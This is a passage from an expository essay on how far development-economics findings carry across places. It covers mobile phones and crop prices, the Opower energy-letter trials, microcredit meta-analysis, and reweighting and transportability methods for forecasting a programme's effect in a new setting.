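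Phones also help farmers, who can check the price in town before the trader arrives. But traders usually get phones first, so for a while their information advantage over farmers grows. In Mozambique, about 82% of households that sold maize sold it in their home village, and more than half sold to travelling traders.

The details fit this explanation. Phones increased traders' margins less in densely populated areas with many towns nearby, where more traders probably compete. In the most favourable of these places, farmers' prices rose. Wealthier households lost less, perhaps because they could wait to sell or take their maize to town. In the 2024 version, Zant reports that the losses shrank over time and suggests that farmers were slower to adopt phones.

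Population density is only a rough stand-in for competition, as Zant acknowledges. The surveys did not follow the same households from year to year. Fewer than half of the prices came from households whose location Zant knew, so he had to infer whether many of the others had a signal. The Mozambique result is good evidence that phones can hurt farmers, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

In Uganda, a phone service seems to have brought in more traders. Bergquist, McIntosh and Startz (2024), in *Search Costs, Intermediation, and Trade*, tested Kudu, a text-message marketplace. Buyers and sellers sent in a quantity, price and location, and a program matched them and put them in touch. Users also received market prices every two weeks. The trial included 110 subcounties and covered 12% of Uganda, according to *Building Agricultural Market Linkages* (2021), from the International Growth Centre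 (IGC), so it was large enough to show changes in whole markets, which a trial with a few hundred farmers would be too small to detect.

Bergquist and colleagues report that excess price dispersion between markets with the service fell by 20% and trade between those markets rose by 6%. They estimate that fixed trade costs, which a trader pays whatever the size of the load, fell by 21%. In a 2021 draft, they also found that new traders entered and existing traders' profits declined. Average prices still did not change. Prices in places with plenty of food and places with little moved closer together, so some farmers gained what others lost.

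The price a farmer receives may also not capture everything he gains. Casaburi and Reed (2014), in *Interlinked Transactions and Pass-Through*, studied cocoa traders in Sierra Leone, where a sale and a loan are often part of one bargain. When the researchers raised the wholesale price that some traders received, those traders passed little of the increase on to farmers as a higher price but became much more likely to give them credit. A researcher who records only prices can therefore miss a benefit that farmers receive as credit. Credit tied to a sale can also stop a farmer from using a phone to find a better buyer, as Srinivasan and Burrell argued about boat owners in southern Kerala.

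### Who pays when food prices rise

The most recent study covers far more places and goods than the others. For FERDI, a French development research foundation, Cariolle and Carroll used 2018–19 surveys of about 59,000 households in eight West African countries, with prices for 146 foods. When two markets were both within 2 km of a phone tower, the gap between their prices was about 1% smaller than it would otherwise have been. For perishable foods such as tomatoes, phones reduced price gaps more when the markets were farther apart, but distance made little difference for salt, sugar and rice.

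Food prices in rural areas near a tower were 5–6% higher, and most of the increase came in places where food had been cheaper than in nearby towns. Cariolle and Carroll think the main reason was higher demand. People with phones found more work off the farm and received money by phone, so they bought more food. Higher prices help farmers who sell food but hurt families who buy their food and have no phone. In rural areas with a signal, each additional phone in a household was associated with roughly 22–25% more spending on food, while households without phones spent less.

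The pattern is plausible, but the sizes of the effects are doubtful. The surveys were taken at one time, so they don't show the same households before and after a tower arrived. About 90% of households already had a phone, so those without one were a small and probably unusual group. Companies don't place towers at random, so Cariolle and Carroll used past lightning strikes, which make towers more expensive to maintain, to predict which places had a signal. The prediction was weak in the rural sample, so the estimates for rural households are less reliable.

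Jensen could not have seen this effect in Kerala because too few people outside the fish trade had phones for the technology to change what ordinary families earned or ate.

The table sets out what people received in each place, what they could do with it, and what happened.

| Place and good | What was new | What people could do with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala, sardines | Phone signal | Boats could land elsewhere before the fish spoiled | Price gaps down by about two-thirds or more; boats' profits up 8–9% |
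| Niger, cowpea | Phone signal | Traders could choose where to buy a crop that stores badly | Gaps down 6%; average farm price unchanged |
| Niger, millet and sorghum | Phone signal | Little, as people could already store grain and wait | No change in gaps or average farm price |
| India, 159 crops | Price texts | Subscribers could compare markets | Gaps 12% wider when texts stopped; no income gain in a separate trial |
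| India, potatoes | Wholesale prices | Little, as farmers sold to middlemen | No significant change in average farm price |
| India, soybeans | Internet kiosks and a new buyer | Farmers could sell to the company | Price up 1.9% |
| Ghana, yams | Price texts | Farmers could haggle | Farm price up 9% in the first year |
| Guinea-Bissau, cashews | Voice messages and texts | Growers could haggle | Farm price up 2% in the second year only |
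| Uganda, farm produce | Phone marketplace | Buyers and sellers could find each other | Gaps down 20%; average price unchanged |
| Mozambique, maize | Phone signal | Traders could find cheap maize, often with few rivals | Farm price down 14–22% |
| West Africa, 146 foods | Phone signal | Phone owners could earn and buy more | Gaps about 1% smaller; rural food prices up 5–6% |

### What a careful reader could have predicted in 2007

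Jensen had warned about two of these conditions, storable goods and bad roads. His warning about storable goods held in Niger and in the eight West African countries. Phones mattered more in remote parts of Niger, though his warning about roads might suggest they would matter least there. Gaps in cowpea prices fell by 7% between markets more than 350 km apart and by 5% between closer ones. Gaps in millet prices fell by 2% between the distant markets and not at all between the closer ones. Traders probably knew least about distant markets, and the price differences were still large enough to pay for a truck.

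Jensen's model also helps predict who would gain, because in it a trip pays only when the load is large enough. A sardine boat could often carry enough. A farmer with a sack or two of cowpea and no vehicle rarely could, while a trader who bought from dozens of farmers easily could. Someone who applied the formula to a Nigerien farmer's load in 2007 would have expected traders to change their routes and farmers to keep selling in the same places.

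The formula would not have predicted the results in Mozambique. The fisherman in Jensen's model chooses between two markets and takes the price he finds there, so no buyer can push it down. Jensen asked fishermen about price-fixing and debts to buyers, which could have prompted a careful reader to check for both elsewhere. But fishermen in his three regions reported neither problem, so the study could not show what phones do where farmers face both. Economists already knew that competition decides who keeps a saving in costs, but a reader would have needed to combine that theory with facts about how many traders visited Mozambican villages.

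These results are also easier to explain now than they would have been to predict, because with five conditions and about a dozen studies, we can find a reason for almost any outcome. Perishability has the best support. Aker and Fafchamps derived its effect from a model and tested it on crops sold in the same markets, and Cariolle and Carroll then found a similar pattern in other countries. The evidence on traders' market power is only suggestive, because it comes from Zant's rough measure of competition and from comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways. Tied credit is the least tested, since the Sierra Leone experiment did not involve phones and none of these studies compared the effect of phones on indebted and debt-free farmers.

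In Ghana, farmers received crop prices by text message, but only the price of yams rose, even though the other crops grew in the same area and the texts came in the same years. A reader who knew all five conditions might still have guessed wrong, because predicting this result also required knowing which crops farmers there haggle over.

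## How often does an effect found in one place recur in another?

The phone studies differed in crop, service, year and method, so we can't tell from their conflicting results how much an effect changes with place alone. To measure that, researchers need to test the same treatment in the same way in many places. One of the few treatments tested that widely is a letter about electricity.

### One letter, 111 trials

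Opower, an American company, sends households letters on behalf of their electricity supplier. Each two-page letter compares a home's electricity use with that of the 100 nearest homes of similar size and suggests ways to use less. Opower could easily leave a random group of households off the mailing list, so it ran nearly every programme as a randomised trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected the results of 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million American households and 58 electricity suppliers.

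The letters cut electricity use by 1.31% on average in the first year. All 111 trials found a saving, ranging from 0.50% to 2.63%. Any one trial would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect at the other sites, but its estimate of the size could have been wrong by a factor of five.

Allcott then tried to predict the other 101 results from the first ten. The conditions were unusually good, with 508,000 households across the country and data on features such as home size, heating and income. The letters saved about 1.7% at the first ten sites and 1.26% at the later ones. Allcott adjusted the forecast for differences between the homes in two ways. The first method gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones, and its forecast was 0.41 percentage points too high, about as far off as the plain average. The second estimated how much each feature of a home changed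 the saving and applied those estimates to the later sites. Its forecast was 0.66 points too high, an error half as large as the true effect. In a nationwide programme, these errors would overstate the first year's savings by $560–920 million.

The second method did worse mainly because of electric heating. At the first ten sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and electrically heated homes were three times as common at the later sites. The method therefore predicted larger savings at the later sites, but the actual savings were smaller. Across the 101 later sites, Allcott found no correlation between predicted and actual effects.

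The missing information was more about the suppliers than the homes. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to get their first ten, and those that agreed tended to serve richer, more environmentally minded areas, where people responded more to the letters. Suppliers owned by investors mostly joined later, once the early results looked good, and their customers responded less. Many suppliers also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, before extending the programme to everyone else. Pritchett and Sandefur had argued in 2013 that effects differ between places mainly because economies and institutions differ, and less because individuals do. If so, even a detailed survey at one site cannot be used to explain why another site will respond differently.

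Allcott calls this site selection bias, the error that arises when the places that agree to be studied respond differently from those that do not. Each of the first ten trials accurately measured the effect on its own households, but together they were misleading about other places because of which sites had taken part, even though ten is more trials than most policies ever get. Repeating a trial reduces the error only if the new sites are not also volunteers of the same kind. Adjusting for the suppliers' characteristics was unreliable until about 25 trials were available, and these characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in savings over time.

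Site selection bias can be dangerous in medicine. In the 1990s, two large American trials found that an operation to clear a hardened artery in the neck worked, but they admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation then nearly doubled, and later records showed significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs. Penda, the Nairobi clinic chain that tested its own AI tool, was also an unusually willing and capable site. Site selection can also understate an effect, for example if the keenest organisations already run good programmes and have little left to improve.

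### Is the difference real, or is it luck?

Two trials of the same treatment in the same town would give different estimates, because random assignment would put different people in the treated group each time. An estimate's standard error is how far it typically falls from the true effect through luck alone. If a service raised monthly incomes by exactly $10 in each of 20 countries, and a trial in each country had a standard error of $8, about a third of the trials would report an effect below $2 or above $18, and about two would report a loss. A reader would probably start looking for reasons why the service had failed in those two countries, even though it had worked equally well in all 20.

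Researchers separate luck from real differences by comparing the spread of the results with the spread that luck would produce. The energy savings from Opower's letters had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across sites, and the average standard error was 0.18. Because independent errors add up in squares, luck accounts for about (0.18 ÷ 0.45)², or 16%, of the variance, and the rest reflects real differences between sites.

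Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020) uses a far more varied data set of results from development programmes. Collins, in *Generalisability*, puts its size at 635 papers and 15,024 estimates, covering 20 types of programme. Vivalt asks how well a set of results predicts the effect of a similar programme in another setting, and judges the prediction by its errors in sign and size.

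Vivalt scored each combination of a programme and an outcome separately. In the median combination, a prediction about another study had the right sign about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The root mean squared error was about 2.5 times the average effect, again at the median. This error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it measures the typical miss but gives large misses extra weight. For a kind of programme that raised incomes by $10 on average, the typical miss would be about $25. That is roughly consistent with the 61% figure, because if effects in different places follow a bell curve with an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $25, about 66% of them are above zero.

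A 2014 draft of the paper, quoted in a forum post titled *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, reports that after one positive and statistically significant result, the next result was also positive and significant only about 32% of the time. A significant result is one that luck would rarely produce if the treatment did nothing. Much of this inconsistency could be luck, because a small trial often misses a real effect. It is more worrying that the next result was significant and negative 7% of the time, because that would happen in fewer than 2.5% of cases if the programme worked equally well in both places.

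Vivalt's numbers measure variation within categories of development programmes, each containing many designs, so they don't show how much one programme's effects would vary if it were copied exactly. Opower, by contrast, sent nearly the same letter everywhere. Lant Pritchett gives an extreme example of how much design can matter, from a review of school technology programmes. Two versions of one programme were tested in the same experiment, in the same place and year and by the same researchers. One raised test scores by 0.32 standard deviations and the other lowered them by 0.58. Vivalt (2020) also found that the variation shrank considerably after accounting for the characteristics of each study.

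### Seven trials of microcredit

Microcredit means small loans to poor people, often to start or expand a business. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) reanalysed data from randomised trials in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. The loans varied much more than Opower's letters. Lenders charged 12% annual interest in Ethiopia and 100% in Mexico, and some lent to individuals and others to groups.

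Someone who wants to know the effect in Morocco could rely on the Moroccan trial alone, which ignores six others. Averaging all seven would use everything, but it assumes that the loans work equally well everywhere. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each country's result part of the way towards the overall average. In its simplest form,

adjusted result = ω × overall average + (1 − ω) × the country's own result,

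where ω = s² / (s² + σ²).

Here s is the standard error of the country's trial, and σ is the standard deviation of the true effects across countries. Suppose the overall average is $10, σ is $10 and one trial reports $30. If that trial has a standard error of $10, ω is one half and the adjusted result is $20. If it is a small trial with a standard error of $30, its estimate is imprecise, so the adjusted result is $12, close to the overall average. If it is a large trial with a standard error of $3, the adjusted result is about $28.

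σ is unknown, so the model estimates it along with everything else. If the seven results differ by more than their standard errors can explain, the estimate of σ is large and each country's estimate stays close to its own result. If chance could explain the differences, the estimate of σ is close to zero and the country estimates are nearly the same. Seven trials give little information about a spread, so Meager used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with starting assumptions about which values are plausible.

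In dollars adjusted for local prices, access to microcredit raised business profits by about $7 every two weeks, compared with average profits of $95. Under the model, there is a 95% chance that the true average effect lies between a loss of $3 and a gain of $24.50. Meager concludes that the loans are unlikely to transform a household's life.

Meager also estimates that about 60% of the variation between the seven trials was due to chance, which suggests that the trials agreed more than they seemed to. The 60% is an average over three measures and six outcomes, such as profit and spending. Averaged over the six outcomes, the most conventional measure gives about 40% and the highest gives about 80%. The seven countries' results are therefore informative about one another, but how informative is less certain than the 60% figure suggests.

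The share due to luck also says little about how safe it is to predict the next place.

| Treatment | Share of variation due to luck | Risk of getting the direction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opower's letters | About 16% | Very low, as all 111 trials found savings |
| Microcredit (business profits) | About 60%, averaged over six outcomes | One in four that profits fall at the next site |

The variation between Opower's sites mostly reflected real differences, but these were small compared with the average saving. Real differences accounted for less of the variation between the microcredit sites, but the average gain there is so close to zero that even modest differences can turn it into a loss. Meager forecasts a 25% chance that profits fall at the next site, a 50% chance that they rise by up to $11 and a 25% chance that they rise by more. Simply averaging the trials would have produced a 95%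 range only about a third as wide as Meager's.

### What carried over about who gained

In the Indian trial, households that already owned a business had large gains. A lender in another country might reasonably have used business ownership to decide whom to lend to. All seven trials recorded whether households already had a business, and six included households with and without one, so Meager could check whether the pattern held elsewhere.

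Households that had no business before the loans arrived gained almost no profit in any of the countries. Those that already had one gained more on average, but their gains varied widely, with negligible effects in some countries and negative estimates in others. The finding about who would not benefit therefore held across countries, but a lender who relied on the Indian result to predict who would benefit would have been too confident.

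*Aggregating distributional treatment effects* (Meager 2022) used trials in seven countries to estimate how access to microcredit affected the whole range of household profits instead of the average. Access made no difference between the 5th and 75th percentiles, and the estimate is precise. The 75th percentile is the profit that three-quarters of households in a trial do not exceed. Above it, the effects were large but uncertain, particularly for households with business experience. This evidence supports a confident forecast that microcredit will leave most of the distribution unchanged, but not a forecast of how much profits at the top will rise.

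The $7 average therefore describes almost no household. It comes mostly from a few households at the top, and a trial's average can change a good deal depending on whether the sample includes one or two very profitable businesses, so Meager treats the percentiles as more reliable than the averages. But like the farmers' incomes in the invented trial, the percentiles do not show what happened to any individual household.

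Seven trials are too few to show which features of a place raise the gains at the top, because the loans and the studies differed in at least seven ways. Meager ranked these differences and found that cheaper loans, smaller loans and lending that did not target women went with somewhat better results, but drew no definite conclusion from the ranking. The forecast for the next site also assumes that that site resembles the first seven. Allcott found that only about 2% of the 1,903 microcredit lenders in a global database had taken part in randomised trials. The participating lenders were older and larger than the rest, made smaller loans and spent less on each borrower, so the forecast may not hold for a small new lender.

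### The same place, a different employer or year

Charities in western Kenya and India had raised pupils' test scores by hiring extra teachers on short contracts. *Scaling-up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this effect depended on who ran the programme. A charity and the Kenyan government each hired such teachers in randomly chosen schools across the country. Scores rose where the charity employed the teachers but did not change where the government did. In the version published in 2018, the researchers found that differences between the teachers explained little of the gap, and they blamed delays and political opposition to the contracts.

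Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, cites the Kenyan study as a case in which similar programmes in similar settings gave different results. Results also differed across the larger collection, where programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after adjusting for sample size. An official who plans to deliver an AI tool through public clinics should therefore expect a smaller effect than a charity achieved in a trial. Nobody knows how much smaller, because the Kenyan study concerned teachers and Vivalt's figures are an average over many kinds of programme.

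An effect can vary as much between years as between employers. In *External Validity in a Stochastic World* (2020), Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry used surveys that followed the same populations for several years. They found that returns to farm investment in India and Ghana, to small businesses in Sri Lanka and to schooling in Indonesia changed markedly from one period to another, and linked the changes to rainfall and prices.

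Suppose that fertiliser raises a farmer's profit by $30 in a wet year and lowers it by $10 in a dry one. If half of all years are wet, the average gain is $10. A trial in one wet year would produce an estimate of about $30. Adding farmers would shrink the standard error without bringing the estimate any closer to $10, because all the farmers had the same rain. The margin of error that researchers usually report accounts for chance variation among people but not between years. Rosenzweig and Udry calculated that allowing for rainfall alone would make it substantially wider. Part of the apparent difference between countries, in microcredit and other fields, may therefore be a difference between the years of the trials.

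### When weaker local evidence is the better guide

If effects vary this much, an official might do better with an imperfect study of the right place than with a randomised trial from elsewhere. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, tested this with studies of microcredit, migration and education. To predict a programme's effect in a given place, they compared a non-randomised estimate from that place with a randomised trial from somewhere else. The local estimate had the smaller mean squared error, which is the square of the typical error that Vivalt used. Its advantage shrank as the number of trials elsewhere grew, but did not necessarily disappear.

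For example, suppose that the local study overstates the effect by $6 because the people who joined the programme were already doing better. A trial abroad has no such bias, but its standard error is $3 and the true effects in any two countries typically differ by $10. Its typical error is √(10² + 3²), or about $10.40, so the local study is more accurate despite its bias. Averaging trials from ten countries would cut the typical error to about $7.50. Even hundreds of trials could not bring it much below $7, because the official's own country differs from the average one. But if true effects in two countries typically differed by only $3, a single foreign trial would have a typical error of about $4.20 and would be the better guide.

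Opower's letters were a case of this second kind. Allcott estimated their effect without using the lottery, first by comparing households' electricity use before and after the letters began, then by also allowing for use at other suppliers in the same state. Both estimates were far from the trial results at the same sites, and trials at other sites predicted those results better. The letters' true effect varied little between sites, but it was only one or two percent of electricity use, so ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide it.

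Meager objects that Pritchett and Sandefur analysed each microcredit trial separately, and so counted chance variation in the results as differences between countries. This matters little to an official who has only one foreign trial, because chance and real differences both make the forecast wrong. It matters more to someone who has several trials, because pooling them removes much of the chance variation and leaves the real differences.

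The advice to trust local evidence is also hard to follow in practice. Researchers can usually tell whether a flawed local estimate is off by $6 or by $60 only by comparing it with a randomised trial in the same place, and an official who has that trial does not need the flawed study. Without the trial, the official has to guess the size of the study's bias, whereas with several foreign trials, the official can at least see how much their results differ.

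## When can a result be carried from one place to another?

If one good trial from abroad shows which kinds of people gained, an official can find out how many such people live in their own country and recalculate the average for that population. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer is right only under four assumptions, which the trial's own data can't confirm.

### The reweighting formula

In an invented example, a phone service raises earnings by 10% for producers who can choose their buyer and does nothing for those who must sell to their lender. Researchers test it in a district where 80% of producers can choose, so the average effect there is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0%, or 8%.

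To write this generally, let x stand for a type of person, τ(x) for the average effect on people of that type, and p(x) for their share of the population. In any population,

average effect = Σ τ(x) p(x),

where Σ means adding up over all the types. So far there is no assumption, because the average over everybody always equals the average of the groups' averages, weighted by the groups' sizes.

The target population has its own effects, τ\*(x), and its own shares, p\*(x). A survey can measure the shares, but nobody there has used the service, so the effects are unknown. The official borrows them from the trial by assuming that people of the same type gain equally in both places, or τ\*(x) = τ(x). The forecast is then

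average effect in the target = Σ τ(x) p\*(x).

In a district where only 25% of producers are free, the forecast is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 0%, or 2.5%. Using the trial's average instead would give a forecast more than three times as high.

Reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. Here it gives each producer in the trial's small tied group 12 times the weight of each free producer. Suppose the trial had 1,000 participants, half of them treated, and earnings had a standard deviation of 30%. The standard error would be about 1.9 percentage points for the original 8% estimate and about 3.2 for the 2.5% forecast, so the forecast would be hard to distinguish from zero even though the trial showed a clear gain.

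Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, tested the formula on simulated data. They simulated 1,000 programmers for whom generative AI made it easier to find faults in code, with the largest gains for novices, and an experiment that recruited mostly novices. The true average gain was 16.7 points. Simply comparing the experiment's two groups greatly overstated it. Reweighting by experience came close on average over 50 runs, though single runs varied a lot. The simulation was designed to satisfy the formula's assumptions, so it is not evidence of how often they hold in practice.

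### What happens when an assumption fails

The forecast of 2.5% is right only if the trial recorded every moderator that differs between the two districts and included every type of producer who lives in the target district. The service must also be the same in both districts, and one producer's use of it must not change what another earns.

Suppose the researchers did not record who owned a vehicle, and that free producers with a vehicle gained 12% while those without one gained 2%. In the trial district, 80% of free producers had a vehicle, which gives the 10% average. In the target district only 20% do, so free producers there gain 4% and the district as a whole gains 1%. The trial's data look the same whether or not vehicles matter, so the official can't detect the problem from them. Allcott's adjusted forecasts for Opower's letters failed in a similar way, because the data described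 homes in detail but much of what mattered was a feature of the suppliers.

If the trial district had no tied producers, the official would have an estimate for only 25% of the target population. If the other 75%, who are tied, lose 5%, the target population loses 1.25% on average, but if they gain as much as free producers, it gains 10%. Frattini and colleagues point out that no statistical method can recover the effect on people whom the experiment had no chance of including. Jensen's survey of Kerala has this gap because his fishermen reported no obligation to sell to a lender.

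The ministry may also deliver something different from what the researchers tested. If the trial's staff phoned producers but the ministry sends texts that half of the free producers can't read, the gain falls to 1.25%. In a real example from Kenya, contract teachers raised test scores when a charity hired them but not when the government did.

Finally, the trial may have reached too few people to change prices. Suppose every free producer in the target district uses the service. They crowd into the same good markets, and their gain halves to 5%. The extra produce also lowers the price that lenders pay tied producers, who lose 2%. The district's average change is then 0.25 × 5% − 0.75 × 2%, or a loss of 0.25%, so the forecast has the wrong sign.

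### Which differences matter

Whether a measured difference between two places needs adjusting for depends on what caused it, as the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) show in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*. In one of their cases, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to use the result in New York. Age changes how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers didn't record it. They did record language skill, which is related to age but doesn't affect the response.

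In an invented example, a treatment raises an older person's outcome by 10 points and does nothing for a younger one. Half the people in Los Angeles are older, and 80% of older people and 20% of younger people there have strong language skills. Researchers who don't know people's ages will find an average gain of 8 points among those with strong skills, 2 among the others and 5 overall. They then learn from a survey that 65% of New Yorkers have strong skills, compared with 50% in Los Angeles. Reweighting the Los Angeles results by New York's skill levels gives a forecast average gain of 5.9 points for New York.

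If New Yorkers are no older than Angelenos and young people there learn languages earlier, the true effect in New York is 5, and reweighting makes a correct forecast worse. If 75% of New Yorkers are older, and skill varies with age as it does in Los Angeles, the true effect is 7.5, and reweighting moves the forecast in the right direction but not far enough. In both cases, 65% of New Yorkers in the survey have the skill, so no amount of data on skills can show which forecast to use.

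Pearl and Bareinboim's solution is a selection diagram. Researchers draw an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, then add a square with an arrow to every variable whose causes may differ between the two places. The square points to skill if New Yorkers learn languages earlier, and to age if they are older. Leaving out a square is a strong claim, because researchers who draw no square pointing to the outcome are assuming that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. A set of algebraic rules called the do-calculus then shows whether a trial in one city and a survey in the other are enough to work out the effect and, if so, gives the formula. If every variable has a square, the trial doesn't help.

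Deciding where the squares belong takes knowledge of both places, which the rules don't provide. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this is more demanding than knowing how things work in one of them. They argue for drawing the diagram anyway because anyone who uses a result from elsewhere is already making such assumptions, even though researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

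A diagram also helps researchers spot types that the treatment itself changes. If the phone service lets some producers repay their lenders, and researchers wait until the end of the trial to record who is free, they will mistake an effect of the service for a moderator, and reweighting by it would give the wrong answer.

In Deaton and Cartwright's terms, a type in the formula is one combination of support factors, the conditions a treatment needs to work. This makes the formula much harder to use than in the two-type example. Five yes-or-no factors, about as many as the phone studies pointed to, make 32 types. A trial of 1,000 people would average about 31 people per type, half of them untreated, which is far too few to estimate an effect for each type.

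The official's survey also has to record all the factors for the same people. If half of producers own a phone and half can choose their buyer, the share with both could be anywhere from none to half. If a producer gains only when all five factors are present, and the factors are independent of each other, then about a third of producers gain when each factor is present for 80% of them, and only about 3% gain when each is present for 50%.

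Researchers can't learn from a trial alone which factors determine whether its result will hold elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright want them to combine trials with theory and other evidence until they know why a treatment works.

### Carrying over a reason instead of a number

Bates and Glennerster address the same problem without calculating a forecast. In their four-step framework, an official sets out the chain of events that is supposed to make the programme work, checks whether the local conditions it depends on hold, assesses how strong the evidence is that people behave as the chain requires, and asks whether local staff can deliver the programme well.

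In rural India, a charity called Seva Mandir ran regular vaccination camps. At some of them, it gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates when the child had finished the schedule. In communities around the camps with gifts, 39% of children were fully vaccinated, against 6% in the comparison communities. Without any gift, 78% of children had still received at least one vaccine, so most parents could reach a clinic and had no strong objection, but they had difficulty coming back. The programme is therefore promising in places where most children get a first vaccine and many drop out later, a pattern Bates and Glennerster found in Sierra Leone, in Karachi in Pakistan and in the Indian state of Haryana.

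Glennerster counts only two published trials of the programme itself in *A practical framework for evidence informed policy*. But more than half a dozen trials, covering six preventive health products in five countries, found that a small price cut sharply raises demand. A gift works much like a price cut. Officials can therefore learn about behaviour from trials elsewhere, but they need local data on conditions and delivery. In Karachi and Haryana the government could pay parents electronically, but few people in poor rural parts of Sierra Leone used mobile money, so the plan there was to test gifts of fortified food.

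Unlike the reweighting formula, this approach can use evidence from trials of other treatments. It can also justify borrowing from places that are very different from the target. Researchers in Chicago designed a tutoring programme for teenage boys who had fallen years behind, drawing partly on trials in Kenya and India in which children learned more when teachers taught at the children's actual level. The boys' maths scores rose substantially. However, the researchers also drew on studies of intensive tutoring in Texas, so the gains can't be credited to the foreign trials alone.

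However, the four steps give only a yes or a no. A ministry may learn that gifts will probably help, but to decide whether they are worth their cost, it also needs to know whether they will raise full vaccination by 33 percentage points, as in India, or by 5. The steps also don't cover what happens when everyone takes part. With vaccines this omission does little harm, because vaccinated children tend to protect others. But a price service could pass all four steps and still leave producers worse off, as in the example where the free producers crowded into the same markets.

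### A test on 142 censuses

Testing a reweighted forecast requires places where the actual effect can also be measured. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, found many such places using census records. Many parents want at least one child of each sex, so those whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Because a child's sex is close to random, each census provides a natural experiment. The researchers measured the effect in 142 census samples from 61 countries, covering nearly 12 million women. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about 4 percentage points, but the effect was close to zero in sub-Saharan Africa and tended to be larger in richer countries.

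The researchers forecast the effect in one sample from another sample, then compared the forecast with the actual effect. When the two places had similar incomes and education, the error was close to zero on average, but it grew quickly as the places became less alike. A gap of about $9,500 in income per person went with an error of about 8 percentage points, twice the size of the average effect. Geographic distance mattered much less. Up to about 10,000 kilometres, the researchers found no clear link between distance and the size of the error. An official who prefers a trial because it took place in a neighbouring country may therefore be using the wrong criterion.

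Dehejia and colleagues then compared ways of adjusting the forecasts, using data from all the other samples. One adjustment used features of the women, such as age and schooling, and another used features of the country, such as income per person, the share of women in work, and location. Both reduced the error in forecasting the chance of a third child, but the country's features reduced it far more. For whether the mother worked, only the country's features helped, and they helped a great deal.

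This agrees with Pritchett and Sandefur's claim that economies and institutions matter more than individuals. It is a problem for single-site studies, because everyone in them lives in the same economy under the same institutions. The finding may be stronger here than elsewhere, since the censuses recorded little about each woman, and some of the country features, such as the share of women in work, are close to the outcomes being studied.

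The forecasts became dependable only with a lot of evidence. The researchers forecast each census year's effects from earlier samples only. Using the sample that was most comparable according to their model gave more accurate forecasts than averaging all the samples or using the nearest country's. But the error stabilized only from about 1985, when they had 54 samples, and even then the forecasts ranged from 2 percentage points too high to 3 too low, for an effect that averages 4.

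The researchers' 95% prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the effect in the next place 95% of the time, almost always did. But the intervals were still wide after more than 100 samples and about 10 million women. Under the researchers' own rule, a decision that depended on whether the effect was above zero would still have required a new study. Adding samples had made the estimate of the average effect very precise, but the researchers could explain why places with similar recorded features had different effects only with better information about those places.

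Few programmes will have conditions this good. Having two children of the same sex is the same "treatment" everywhere, and nobody has to deliver it. The main flaw is that parents in some countries choose the sex of their children, but leaving out China, India, Nepal and Vietnam barely changed the results.

In the same data, the single sample that best predicted all the others came from the middle of the range, the United States in 1980. If only one study is possible, the best place for it is therefore near the middle, which researchers can find in advance by comparing countries' recorded features. Once several studies exist, researchers learn most from the next one if it is in a place unlike those already covered.

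### How wrong could the forecast be?

An official who suspects that a moderator is missing can still ask how much it would have to matter. The economists Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, start from trials whose participants volunteered. They first adjust for the recorded differences between the volunteers and the whole population, and note how far the estimate moves. They then use the approximation

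total error ≈ Ψ × error due to recorded differences.

Ψ is 1 if the unrecorded reasons for volunteering are unrelated to how much people gain. It is 2 if unrecorded differences add as much error as recorded ones, in the same direction.

In one example, a Chinese call centre offered staff the chance to work from home. About half volunteered, and a lottery among the eligible volunteers decided who could. Working from home raised the volunteers' job performance by 0.271 on the study's scale. Volunteers had longer commutes and more often had children, and adjusting for these and other observed differences raised the forecast for all eligible workers to 0.289. Ψ is the ratio of the total error in applying the volunteers' result to all eligible workers to the part of that error explained by observed differences. If Ψ were 2, the forecast would be 0.309. For the true effect on all eligible workers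 to be zero, Ψ would have to be −14.7, so the total error would be about 15 times as large as the observed part and in the opposite direction.

That seems unlikely, but the method can make a result look more robust than it is. If researchers record only traits that have little to do with the effect, adjusting for them will hardly move the estimate, however much an unrecorded trait matters. Andrews and Oster trust their example because commuting time and children are obvious reasons to want to work from home. The approximation also applies only when the trial's participants are part of the target population and not very different from it, so it would suit a researcher generalising from volunteers to the rest of a firm better than an official applying the results of a trial from another country.

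Gechter's method suits the official better because it uses information from the target itself. In *Generalizing the Results from Social Experiments* (Gechter, 2015), the official can't see how people in the target respond to a programme, but can see their outcomes without it. If people of the same recorded type have different outcomes without the programme in the study site and in the target, something unrecorded must differ between the two places.

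Gechter illustrates this with a fictional payment to parents who enrol their children in school. In the trial district it raises enrolment from one third to two thirds. In the target district, half of children are already enrolled. Let a be the chance that a child who would have been enrolled anyway is enrolled under the programme, and b the chance for a child who would otherwise have been out of school. The trial shows only that

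a/3 + 2b/3 = 2/3,

and the effect in the target, if a and b are the same there, is

a/2 + b/2 − 1/2.

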